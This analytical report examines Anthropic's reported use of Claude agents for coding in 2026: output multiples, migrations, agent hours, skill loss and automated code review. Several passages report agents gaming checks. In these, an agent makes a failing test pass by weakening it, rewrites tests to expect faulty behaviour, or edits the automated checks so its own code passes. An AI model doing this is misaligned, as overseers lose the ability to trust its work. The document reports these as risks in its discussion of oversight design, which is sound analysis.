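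Anthropic's chart divides code by the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored a change in the previous twelve months. A salesperson who built one small tool in January would stay in that count until the following January and lower the average. 金融界 uses the word "engineer", so the filing may divide by a smaller group. That would matter if staff outside engineering now contribute a lot of code. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's October employment study, reports that coding tools let non-technical staff develop software themselves, and that technical teams make up 56% of employees. If the filing divided everybody's code by technical staff alone, and non-technical staff contributed just as much per head, the multiple would be 1.8 times too high. That error would be large, but much smaller than the jump.

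Kwa thought a changing denominator was unlikely to have distorted the June figure much. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, was less sure that the choice of population could be ignored.

### Possible causes of the jump

Unattended agents are the best documented of the possible causes. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), the Tencent technology news service's account of the employment study, reports that AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than employees for the first time in March 2026, counting both autonomous agents and those that staff directed. By August, the agents that staff directed were working six times as many hours as employees, not counting fully autonomous groups of agents. Agents that need no supervision can produce code overnight, so adding more of them could raise output without changing an engineer's day. Any figure for how much merged code they produced in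 the third quarter is a guess.

腾讯科技 also lists codebase migrations among the jobs Anthropic gives its agents, along with writing tests, checking code and maintaining infrastructure. A migration moves a program to a new language or a new set of components. Translating a million-line program adds a million lines to the count, although the program still does the same things. But if 1,000 engineers each wrote only 50 lines a day in 2024, a rise from 8 to 45 times that level would add about 120 million lines over a quarter with 65 working days. One or two migrations are unlikely to be that large, so migrations could explain the rise only if many teams ran big ones in the same three months.

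New models probably contributed to the rise. Code per engineer rose 2.3 times in the first quarter of 2026, when, according to Kwa, Anthropic had Mythos Preview. That is the largest increase on record to coincide with a new model, and the third quarter's increase was more than twice as large. Newer models might also write longer code for the same job, but Kwa gave a good reason to doubt that this drove the growth up to June. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, so it had less and less human code left to replace with longer code. This argument is stronger for the third quarter. If Claude had taken over the last 20% of the code and used twice as many lines for it, the total would have grown by only 20%. For longer code to explain the third quarter's growth, the code Claude was already writing would also have had to become much longer, which could happen if engineers no longer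 had time to read it.

A broader count could produce a jump of this size without any change in how people work, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic changed its measure. The jump seems likely to have several causes, with unattended agents or a broader count accounting for most of it. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the second-quarter multiple on the same measure as the third-quarter one.

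### How much code people would still be writing

If output per engineer was 45 times the 2024 level and Claude wrote 90% of the code, the 10% written by people would be 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers would be writing far more code by hand than they did before coding agents existed. That is hard to believe, given that one employee quoted in Anthropic's June paper said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself".

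If an engineer still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, hand-written code would be at most 1/45 of the total, or 2.2%, and Claude's share would be about 98%. If the code that Claude did not write had instead stayed at its second-quarter level, about 1.6 times an engineer's output in 2024, Claude's share would be about 96%. Both figures are consistent with "over 90%". Anthropic sells coding agents, so it has an obvious reason to publish 98% if it can, although its lawyers may have preferred a figure well below the actual share.

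As in the June count, some of the remainder may be auto-generated code, which would close the gap if it made up 8% of the total.

The two figures may also be in different units, with Claude's share measured in commits and the 45-fold rise in lines. If people made 10% of the commits, and each was a fifth as long as one of Claude's, they would have written about 2% of the lines, which is roughly as many lines per engineer as in 2024.

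The different dates don't help to reconcile the two figures. Claude's share of the code is for September, while the 45-fold figure is an average over July to September. If output per engineer was still climbing and had reached 60 times the 2024 level by September, 10% of it would be six times what an engineer produced in 2024. Claude's share would then have to be above 98% for hand-written code per engineer not to have grown.

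### Lines against commits

Commits per engineer have grown much less than lines of code. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the employment study, reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Code per engineer rose 18-fold, from 2.5 times the 2024 level in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 45 times in the third quarter of 2026. If both figures covered the same period, the average commit would have become about 3.5 times as long.

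The figures for commits and code per engineer probably don't cover the same period. 腾讯科技 says commits rose fivefold within six months, which would end around June. Code per engineer grew only 3.2 times between the fourth quarter and the second, so the average commit shrank by more than a third over that time. Much of the work Anthropic described from that spring would have had this effect. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Small fixes like these add many commits but relatively few lines.

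If commits had stayed the same length, engineers would have had to make 5.6 times as many in the third quarter as in the second, more growth in one quarter than the study found in half a year. Alternatively, commits may have suddenly become much longer, which would fit with migrations or a broader count of code.

This check is rough too. The study starts from a single month, December, when engineers were probably already producing more than the average for the quarter. Setting the December level at 3 instead of 2.5 reduces the growth in lines from 18-fold to 15-fold. Wilmers and colleagues also smoothed the monthly figures into a curve, which can shift the value at either end. Squashing commits also lowers the count without changing the code.

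Commits have also risen sharply outside Anthropic. According to the June paper, GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average. These figures cover the whole site, so the rise includes commits from new users as well as more commits from existing ones.

### Engineers who adopted agents and engineers who did not

All of these multiples compare one period with another, and much else changed at Anthropic in between, including its staff, which tripled in a year. To isolate the effect of coding agents, Wilmers and colleagues followed individual engineers over time, comparing 192 who adopted agents with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions.

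The statistical method, two-way fixed effects, removes the effect of anything constant about a person, such as a habit of writing long programs, and anything that affected everybody in the same month, such as a company-wide deadline. Suppose an engineer goes from 1,000 to 4,000 lines a month after adopting agents, while a colleague without agents goes from 1,200 to 1,500 over the same months. The method attributes 300 of the adopter's 3,000 extra lines to growth that would have happened anyway and the other 2,700 to the agents.

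Output rose quickly after adoption, by a statistically significant amount. PyTorchKR describes the outcome as the amount of code added, while 腾讯科技 describes it as code submissions, and neither gives the size of the increase. The result is good evidence that agents raised output at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish whether the increase was twofold or twentyfold.

Engineers chose when to start using agents, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge. Someone about to build a large new feature has a good reason to try an agent that month, and would have written more code that month anyway. The method can't remove this effect, because a new project affects one engineer rather than everyone. The 74 non-adopters are also an unusual comparison group, because they worked at the company that makes Claude Code. Some may have had jobs that involve little coding, and others may have written less because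 they were busy reviewing their colleagues' new output. Each of these would make the agents look more effective than they were. The low threshold for adoption would make them look less effective, since an engineer who opened five sessions a month counts as an adopter just like one who ran agents all day.

The study also compared the quality of agent-written and hand-written code, matching code that the same person had committed in the same month and the same folder. It measured how much of each kind was deleted within 90 days, how much was deleted to fix a bug, and how often somebody explicitly reversed the change. It also counted signs of unfinished work, such as notes to fix something later or comments that switch off an automatic style check. Agent-written and hand-written code had similar rates of deletion and reversal, with no statistically significant difference.

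That is reassuring about code that breaks things, but much less informative about code that nobody needed. An unused chart-drawing tool can stay in a codebase for years because deleting it takes work too. The comparison also can't cover most of the period behind the 45-fold figure, because code merged after 18 July had been in place for less than 90 days when the study came out on 16 October.

Outside Anthropic, measured effects are far smaller. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub in early 2026. Engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Lines of code may have grown by more than 24%, since pull requests can get longer. Anthropic's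 engineers had also been using such agents for longer and could try new models before customers did. Even so, a 24% increase is far less than a fivefold rise in commits.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that had adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less because code review limited the gain. Code per engineer could therefore rise much faster than the amount of software that reaches users.

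### How much useful work the extra code represents

Anthropic warned against reading its multiples as productivity gains. In June it wrote that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold rise was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It added that it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive for padding code. IT之家 reports a similar warning in the October study that more code does not mean better code or better business results, although Anthropic had seen no sign of falling quality.

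Part of the overstatement comes from code written with AI being longer. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. Among the ten developers who completed both kinds of task, those done with AI had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Using a central value of 1.83, Kwa calculated that an eightfold rise in lines would equal about a 4.4-fold rise in code of the older, terser sort. The same correction would reduce the 45-fold rise to about 25-fold. Kwa called the central value "sketchy", and it comes from models much older than the ones Anthropic used in 2026.

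The rest comes from code that works but has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of a project's task dependencies and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one sanity check. In a comment, Rush guessed that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very low value, which would reduce the eightfold rise to roughly 2.5-fold.

The most direct evidence on useful output is a poll that Anthropic took in March 2026 of 130 people across its research teams. Respondents estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. In the same quarter, code per engineer was 5.8 times the 2024 level. One would expect the poll to give a lower multiple, because its wording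 excludes the extra tools and diagrams that a count of lines includes.

Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than four. It noted that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Anthropic's researchers were using much better models and had far more practice with them, so an error that large is unlikely. They answered in March, though, four months before the start of the quarter in which code per engineer reached 45 times the 2024 level.

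## How engineers direct Claude and where their time goes

On 20 October 2026, Katelyn Lesse, who heads Anthropic's platform engineering team, told a conference that Claude writes all the code her team needs to build and maintain its systems. The team had about 200 people in the summer and looks after the company's core services, developer tools and product infrastructure, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*. Its engineers design the systems and verify the results.

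Lesse's claim is easy to believe, because some teams must be near 100% if the company-wide share is over 90%. With her team's share already that high, it can't reflect further changes in how the team works. For example, agents are now allowed to repair the team's tests without a person's involvement. A bad repair can't directly break anything for customers, because tests don't run in the product, but it can hide a bug if an agent makes a failing test pass by having it check less. Anthropic is also considering how to let agents change the rest of the codebase on their own. Lesse said that engineering managers were still very cautious about this, but that the limits on what agents may do alone were shifting.

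### From choosing a task to accepting the result

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers still decided task by task whether to use Claude. One told Anthropic's interviewers that a task of less than ten minutes was probably not worth giving to Claude. Another preferred to do some tasks by hand rather than explain to Claude how the team's code worked. By 2026, at least one team no longer made that decision. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, the director of engineering for Claude Code, could not recall seeing a commit made without Claude's help in the previous four months.

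Her team finds it harder to decide what to build. Its six-month roadmap was out of date by the third month, so the team now plans only a little way ahead, builds prototypes and lets colleagues try them. In a talk published by InfoQ, a Claude Code engineer described shipping a feature and removing it about two weeks later. A team that had spent months writing that feature by hand would have found it harder to give up.

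A prototype can replace the design document for a small feature, but a large migration needs written rules because hundreds of agents may have to follow them. Anthropic described two migrations in a guide for customers, *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*. Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Mike Krieger moved an internal tool from Python to TypeScript.

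Sumner worked out the rules in conversation with Claude, settling ambiguous cases one by one, and had eight agents check them for different kinds of common mistake. Sumner then tested the rules on three files. One agent translated the files by following the rules, a second translated them as an experienced Rust programmer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems before they could spread to all 1,448 files.

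Anthropic recommends that engineers decide how to check that the new program works before they write the rules. The same tests have to run on the old program and the new one. The old program should pass them and a deliberately broken copy should fail, which confirms that the tests can detect faults. Krieger used seven realistic scenarios and counted every difference in behaviour as a bug. Claude then wrote a larger set of tests, ran it on four successive nights and fixed small faults that the scenarios had missed.

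Once the rules and tests are in place, a script distributes the files to many agents at once. Krieger used 12 agents running a smaller model for the main translation. In the process Anthropic recommends, two more agents check each translation for faults and another settles their disagreements. A person starts the process but doesn't write each agent's instructions. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny in June as saying that in most Claude Code sessions "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting".

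During a migration, an agent that is unsure how to translate a piece of code leaves a note there and continues, so nobody has to answer hundreds of questions. In an ordinary session, the agent stops and asks. These interruptions became rarer as models improved. Anthropic's staff sent an average of 6.2 messages per session in February 2025 and 4.1 in August, according to the company's usage records.

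Krieger ran his whole migration three times, throwing away the first two results and revising the rules after each. When errors repeat, Anthropic advises engineers to correct the rule that caused them and have agents redo the affected files, rather than patch the errors by hand. This makes sense only when redoing the work is cheap. Sumner's migration used about $165,000 worth of tokens at customer prices, while Anthropic says a million-line migration used to cost $3 million to $4 million.

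Sumner's agents produced a million lines in less than two weeks, and the new version passed every existing test before the merge. Nineteen bugs turned up afterwards, so even a large set of tests had gaps. Anthropic also chose both migrations as examples to promote its product, and it would have been unlikely to choose a failed one.

### The platform team's migration from Python to Rust

Lesse's example was a large codebase that her team moved from Python, a convenient but relatively slow language, to Rust, which uses the computer more efficiently. This was probably the Messages API, the interface through which customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps send requests to Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), published on 25 November, says the company made the move because traffic had grown about 1,800-fold since early 2024. The new version uses roughly 70% less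 processor time, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but preparing it for customers took months. Anthropic explained that checking work is usually easier than doing it, as with a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but very little to check. Translating a program with thorough tests is similar, because Claude can keep trying until every test passes. But no set of tests fully defines correct behaviour for a live service, because its customers come to depend on quirks that nobody planned.

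Suppose the Python version accepted the number 100 even when a customer's program sent it as text. A Rust version that rejected the text form could pass every test and still break that customer's product.

The team therefore used the old API to check the new one. Groups of Claude agents tracked down differences between the two versions and fixed them. Lesse said her engineers designed the checks, while agents did much of the detailed checking as well as the coding. So the number of months the work took doesn't measure how many hours people spent on it.

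The time spent checking code limits how much faster coding can speed up a project. If writing the new version by hand had taken six months and checking it had taken four, cutting the writing to a week would have made the whole project only about 2.4 times as fast.

### Agent hours

Lesse and Fung described their own teams. Nathan Wilmers, Regina Catipon, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory studied the whole company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. These four researchers work at the Anthropic Institute, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). They combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards for job candidates, and they interviewed 17 employees in depth.

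The logs and calendars are better evidence than the self-reports in the August 2025 survey. The interviews show what kinds of problems people have, but 17 people out of more than 3,500 are too few to show how common those problems are. The researchers were studying their own employer and used records that outsiders can't inspect.

PyTorchKR reports that in August 2026, staff-directed agents worked six hours for every employee hour across the company and 19 hours for every employee hour in the research organisation. For someone with a 40-hour week, six to one means 240 agent hours, which takes six agents running throughout the working day or one or two running day and night. Nineteen to one takes four or five agents running day and night.

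These ratios don't mean that agents did six or 19 times as much work as people. If a new model does a job in half the time, the agent hours halve while the output stays the same. Krieger's first two runs used agent hours, although none of their code survived. Having two agents criticise the work of a third also adds hours without adding code, even if it improves the result.

Sumner's migration gives an idea of how much of agents' output never reaches a codebase. The agents produced 690 million tokens for about a million lines of code, or about 690 tokens a line. A line of code usually takes about ten tokens, so well over 90% of what they wrote must have been something else, such as reasoning, reviews and discarded drafts.

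### How long agents wait for people

Agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. PyTorchKR, 腾讯科技, Dominguez and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) all describe the study's figure as a share of session time. However, the summary of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80% of session "delays" to waiting for people, which would be a much weaker finding. If a ten-hour session included two hours of delays, waiting for people would take up 1.6 hours, or 16% of the session.

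The summary is almost certainly wrong. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software blogger Lorin Hochstein (2026) read the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. That reading is consistent with agents waiting for 80% of session time, but not with 16%.

Even if everybody answered their agents immediately, Anthropic might not get five times as much from them. An agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. adds 15 hours of waiting, but this costs almost nothing because an idle agent uses hardly any computing power. Faster models also increase the share of time agents spend waiting. An agent that works for 20 minutes and then waits 20 minutes for an answer spends half its time waiting. If a new model does the same work in five minutes and the person still takes 20 minutes to answer, the share rises to 80%. Hochstein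 also noted that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The six-to-one ratio is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether agent hours include waiting. If they do, and the 80% waiting share held in August, agents actively worked only about 1.2 hours for each employee hour. If they don't, the average employee had about 30 hours of sessions open for each hour worked, equivalent to seven sessions open day and night. 腾讯科技 describes the agent hours as working time, which suggests that they exclude waiting.

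### Managing agents

Wilmers and colleagues call the job of running agents "meta-work". It includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards, setting one agent to check another, and giving agents performance reviews. Meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29%. These are shares of sessions and may differ from shares of working time. Agent use grew steeply over the same months, so the number of meta-work sessions probably grew by much more than their share did.

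Staff need dashboards and automatic checks because they can't read everything their agents write. The study converted a week of agents' output per person into reading time, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, though a week has only 168 hours. Much of this output is presumably working notes and failed attempts that nobody needs to see, but an engineer who reads it for 20 hours a week still sees less than 5% of it.

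Engineers spend some of the time Claude saves on repairing its work. In the August 2025 survey, some engineers reported spending considerably more time on certain kinds of task when they used Claude. They generally said this was because they had to debug and clean up its code, and because code they hadn't written was harder to understand.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The researchers suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which they have to discuss with one another. But Anthropic also tripled in size over about the same period, and people in larger companies usually have more colleagues to coordinate with, so the increase is weak evidence of AI's effect.

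### Hochstein's reading of the study

Hochstein interprets these changes through cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that emerged in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over the control of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work and creates new work, rather than simply reducing it. Anthropic's engineers fit this description well because they write little or no code and now supervise Claude, which produces more text than they can read.

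They also have to decide which agent to deal with first. One engineer in the study compared agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to a paper from over twenty years ago by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues on what automation needs to be a good "team player". Two of their requirements are that an agent has a model of what the people around it believe and do, and that it watches them to work out what they currently intend. An agent that doesn't know its engineer is dealing with a system failure can't judge whether its question can wait.

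Some employees have tried to solve the problem with another agent that sorts the requests. It can put urgent requests ahead of trivial ones, but it needs to know what the engineer is doing to decide whether to interrupt. Anthropic's working habits may gradually provide that information. According to the study, private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Discouraging private work gives agents more information about what employees are doing, but it also reduces employees' privacy.

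### Whether engineers lose the skill to supervise

Engineers who stop writing code may lose the skill they need to catch Claude's mistakes. Anthropic called this the "paradox of supervision" in its 2025 study. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of code and documentation unrelated to the bug, and learns from it how the system works. Claude can go straight to the bug, so the engineer learns less. In the same study, a security engineer needed experience to recognize that a solution from Claude was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented but inexperienced colleague might propose.

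Some employees occasionally do a task by hand to stay in practice, even when they know Claude could do it. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and another said that exploring ideas with Claude had made learning faster. One engineer said that people who worry about getting rusty assume programming will go back to how it was, which the engineer did not expect.

Others compared the change to earlier ones, such as when newer languages began managing a computer's memory and most programmers stopped learning to do it by hand. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those languages manage memory by fixed rules and programmers seldom need to check the result. Claude can make a different mistake each time, so somebody or something has to keep checking its code.

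The migrations suggest that engineers can supervise Claude without reading most of its code if they design good tests. Designing them takes less skill in writing Rust, but it still takes detailed knowledge of what the old system did and which of its quirks customers rely on. Engineers gained much of that knowledge by building and repairing such systems themselves, and they still need it when something breaks. Palcuie (2026), an Anthropic engineer responsible for keeping the company's services running, rated Claude as superhuman at searching logs in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, but found that it still confused correlation with causation when diagnosing failures.

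The evidence on skill loss consists of engineers' self-reports from August 2025, when most had been using coding agents for only a few months. People are poor judges of skills they rarely use, and a year later the engineers were using those skills even less. Regular tests in which engineers look for bugs planted in Claude's code would give much clearer evidence.

A senior engineer told Anthropic's interviewers that they had learned what a right answer looks like through years of doing things "the hard way", and that a beginner using AI would have to make a deliberate effort to learn the same thing. Hochstein worries that if the industry follows Anthropic in hiring fewer junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. In 2025, one Anthropic engineer was more hopeful, expecting better safeguards, better teaching materials and learning from mistakes to make up for the lost practice.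 It takes years to train a senior engineer, so a shortage would become obvious only long after companies had stopped hiring beginners.

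## How code written by Claude is reviewed before it is merged

Anthropic's engineers can no longer check Claude's work by reading all of it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) reports that the company's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects, received about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. 30,000 changes a day is about 15 for each member of Anthropic's technical staff. At ten minutes per change, each person would spend two and a half hours a day reading them.

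The twelvefold increase also makes a broader count seem less likely to explain most of the third-quarter jump in code per engineer. Counting more scripts and experiments would not multiply the number of changes that reach the codebase.

### The checks on a change to Claude Code

According to Anthropic, writing code rarely slows down the Claude Code team any more, but verification, code review and security do. The team keeps its code in a separate repository and published its review process in October. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without the first agent's context.

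The pull request then goes through conventional automated checks, which look for style and type errors, run the tests on several platforms and build the program. Any failure blocks the merge. AI agents search the change for bugs, and other agents vote on whether each suspected bug is real. A separate AI review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the merge.

A classifier sorts changes by risk and determines whether zero, one or two people have to approve each change. A merge queue then repeats the checks on the newest version of the codebase. This catches changes that work separately but not together, as when one agent renames a function while another adds code that uses the old name.

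After the merge, the change is controlled by a flag that lets the team turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the latest version, and finally users on the slower stable version. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag, write a fix or remove the change from the codebase.

Some changes need a person's approval however small they are, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a programmer who runs a similar process, lists billing, the auto-updater and the files that configure the automated checks. A broken updater may be unable to deliver its own repair, and an agent that can edit the checks can make its own code pass.

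The team aims to have at most one person involved in most pull requests. That person can be the author, who may have read little of the change. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how much they comment and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks the rates of reverts and incidents, because engineers could lose the time saved on review to repairs.

Wang says that asking whether a human read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. This is reasonable, but it makes the classifier very important, because a one-line change can look harmless and still break something that depends on it.

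### The Code Review tool

Anthropic also sells its AI review to business customers as Code Review, which it launched in March 2026. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes it as the system Anthropic ran on nearly every pull request of its own. Several agents work in parallel, reading a change and the code around it, and each looks for a different kind of error. A verification step checks every suspected bug against what the code does and discards false alarms. The tool then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

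*Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, lists three labels for findings. "Important" means developers should fix the bug before merging, "Nit" means the issue is minor, and "Pre-existing" means the bug was in the codebase before the change. None of these labels blocks a merge by default, and a review that crashes doesn't block one either. Customers therefore have weaker protection than the Claude Code team unless they set up their own system to block merges when the tool labels a finding "Important".

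The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it used the review tool to 54% afterwards. If the code was no worse than before and most of the extra comments were justified, people had been missing or ignoring something worth a comment in more than a third of pull requests. But Anthropic did not define "substantive", and a reviewer that comments more will raise this figure whether or not it prevents more failures. The number of bugs that reached users before and after would be better evidence.

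The tool also finds more issues in larger pull requests, but fewer per line. It found issues in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 per pull request, and in 31% of those with under 50, averaging 0.5. That is fewer than 0.75 issues per 100 changed lines in the large pull requests and more than one per 100 in the small ones. Either large changes contain more routine code or the agents overlook more in them.

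Engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, although busy engineers may not bother to mark a finding they disagree with. The figure doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed. Anthropic's best example is a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken its authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem.

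A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs customers $15 to $25. At those prices, reviewing each of the monorepo's 30,000 daily changes once would cost $450,000 to $750,000 a day. Anthropic presumably pays much less for its own model, and simple changes get a lighter review, but reviewing code with agents at this scale is still expensive.

In March, Anthropic wrote that Code Review "won't approve PRs", because approval was "still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team's lowest-risk changes no longer needed a person's approval.

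### Fifty rounds in one night

An AI reviewer can keep asking for corrections indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In such a loop, one agent fixes the problems another finds, and each fix gives the reviewer new code to criticise. Fifty average reviews would cost a customer $750 to $1,250. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

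Capping review rounds saves money, but later rounds can still be useful. On one of paddo's pull requests, round after round of review reported more bugs in the program's refund handling. Many were real, though some may have come from the previous round's fixes. A change that still has serious bugs after three rounds probably needs a new design, so it makes sense to ask its author to rethink it.

InfoQ also reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. This can be useful. For one early customer, Code Review found an old bug that silently wiped a store of encryption keys each time the system synchronised. But an author who wants to merge a small fix shouldn't have to repair everything near it. The "Pre-existing" label lets a team deal with old bugs separately, and the documentation suggests a rule that limits later reviews to important findings.

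The team acknowledges that its process is incomplete. InfoQ's summary mentions a control that the team does not yet have, without naming it.

### Whether anyone has to understand the whole codebase

The most disputed claim in the October post is that nobody needs a complete mental model of how all the parts of Claude Code fit together. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, an anonymous commentary, claudenews (2026) interprets this to mean that Claude can explain whichever part an engineer needs at the time. The commentator objects that even if engineers can manage without full understanding most of the time, someone may still need it occasionally. If Claude both writes and explains the code, the team also needs a way to notice when an explanation is confidently wrong.

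Few people ever understood the whole of a large program, so the claim is modest if taken literally. It matters more whether somebody understands each part well enough to recognise a bad explanation of it. Engineers used to gain some of that understanding by reading one another's changes. Wang lists two jobs for code review, finding faults and building shared understanding, and agents can do much less of the second.

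An example from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, shows how easily engineers can lose track of changes to their code. Cat Wu of Anthropic had not yet dealt with an issue when a teammate's Claude noticed and fixed it. Wu found out only when her own Claude saw that the fix had already been merged. Nothing went wrong, and the fix arrived sooner, but two people on the same team could each have believed that the program still worked the old way.

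Some companies make sure someone understands each part of their code by giving it an owner who must approve every change. In an interview with InfoQ (2026), a conference speaker named Shevchenko discussed letting owners rely on AI approval for their own changes. This gives engineers a strong reason to become owners, since they no longer have to wait for a colleague's review. But if only a few engineers become owners, they still spend almost all their time reviewing everyone else's AI-generated changes.

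### When the reviewer is the same model

Claude writes most of Claude Code, and paddo points out that every AI reviewer in the team's process is Claude too. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of bug 30% of the time. Five reviewers would all miss it in about one case in 400 if their misses were independent, but in 30% of cases if they shared the same blind spot.

Voting can remove false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that every agent overlooked, because the verifiers vote only on bugs that another agent has already found. Having an agent read the change in a fresh context helps somewhat more, because it doesn't inherit the first agent's assumptions about the task, though it still has the habits that both agents learned in training.

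To see what Claude had missed, paddo checked five weeks of logs. On 51 occasions, a model from another company reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these reviews found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let a user read other users' files.

These numbers exaggerate the problem. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review, which was also run at medium effort. There is also no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. The programmer's repeated tests are more convincing on that point. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another, no company's model succeeded,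 so a second model won't catch everything Claude misses.

Osmani raised the same objection in June, four months before co-writing the team's post. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) warns that when models write, review and judge code, they have "broadly correlated blind spots", especially if they come from the same family. It cites an engineer who ran four companies' review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by just one of the four tools. Some of the findings may have been false alarms, and two tools can report one bug at different lines, so the real overlap was probably larger. Even so, each tool clearly missed much of what the others found.

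In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) advises readers to stop reading changes line by line unless the software is truly critical, but also recommends having a second family of models review the changes. Anthropic may not want to send its code to a competitor for this review. It could run another company's open-weight model on its own computers, although the best of those are some months behind Claude.

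Tests are less vulnerable to shared blind spots, because a program either produces the expected result or doesn't. But Claude writes many of the tests too. Osmani describes agents that change how a program behaves and then rewrite a test to expect the new, faulty behaviour. Mutation testing can expose weak tests by changing a line of code and checking whether any test fails, but it can't reveal a misunderstanding of what the program was supposed to do.

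Anthropic also tests the reviewer. Every past incident becomes a test case, and the team keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it improves the score. This should stop the reviewer from missing the same bug twice. It helps less with kinds of failure the team has not yet had.

### Reverts, incidents and defects

From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Without the actual rates, it is unclear whether the number of reverts also fell. For example, if the team reverted 50 of 1,000 pull requests in June and 60 of 2,000 in September, the rate would have fallen from 5% to 3% even though the number of reverts rose.

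claudenews (2026), in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*, suggests other reasons for the fall. The team may have become better at choosing low-risk work for agents, or its flags may absorb failures before they become obvious. An engineer who turns off a faulty feature or quickly writes another fix doesn't have to revert anything. Splitting work into smaller pull requests could also lower the share. The September changes had been in place for only two to six weeks when the post appeared, so the team may have reverted a few more since.

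Still, the figures are encouraging, because the revert rate would probably have risen if reducing human review had caused many bad changes. Incidents matter more to users than reverts do, but the results at the start of the post cover only merges and reverts. The nineteen bugs from the Bun migration are still the best-documented faults in Anthropic's public accounts.

Figures from other companies are much worse. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, followed 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani reports that in Faros's March 2026 data, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. Part of the increase may have other causes, since teams that adopt AI quickly often also change much else.

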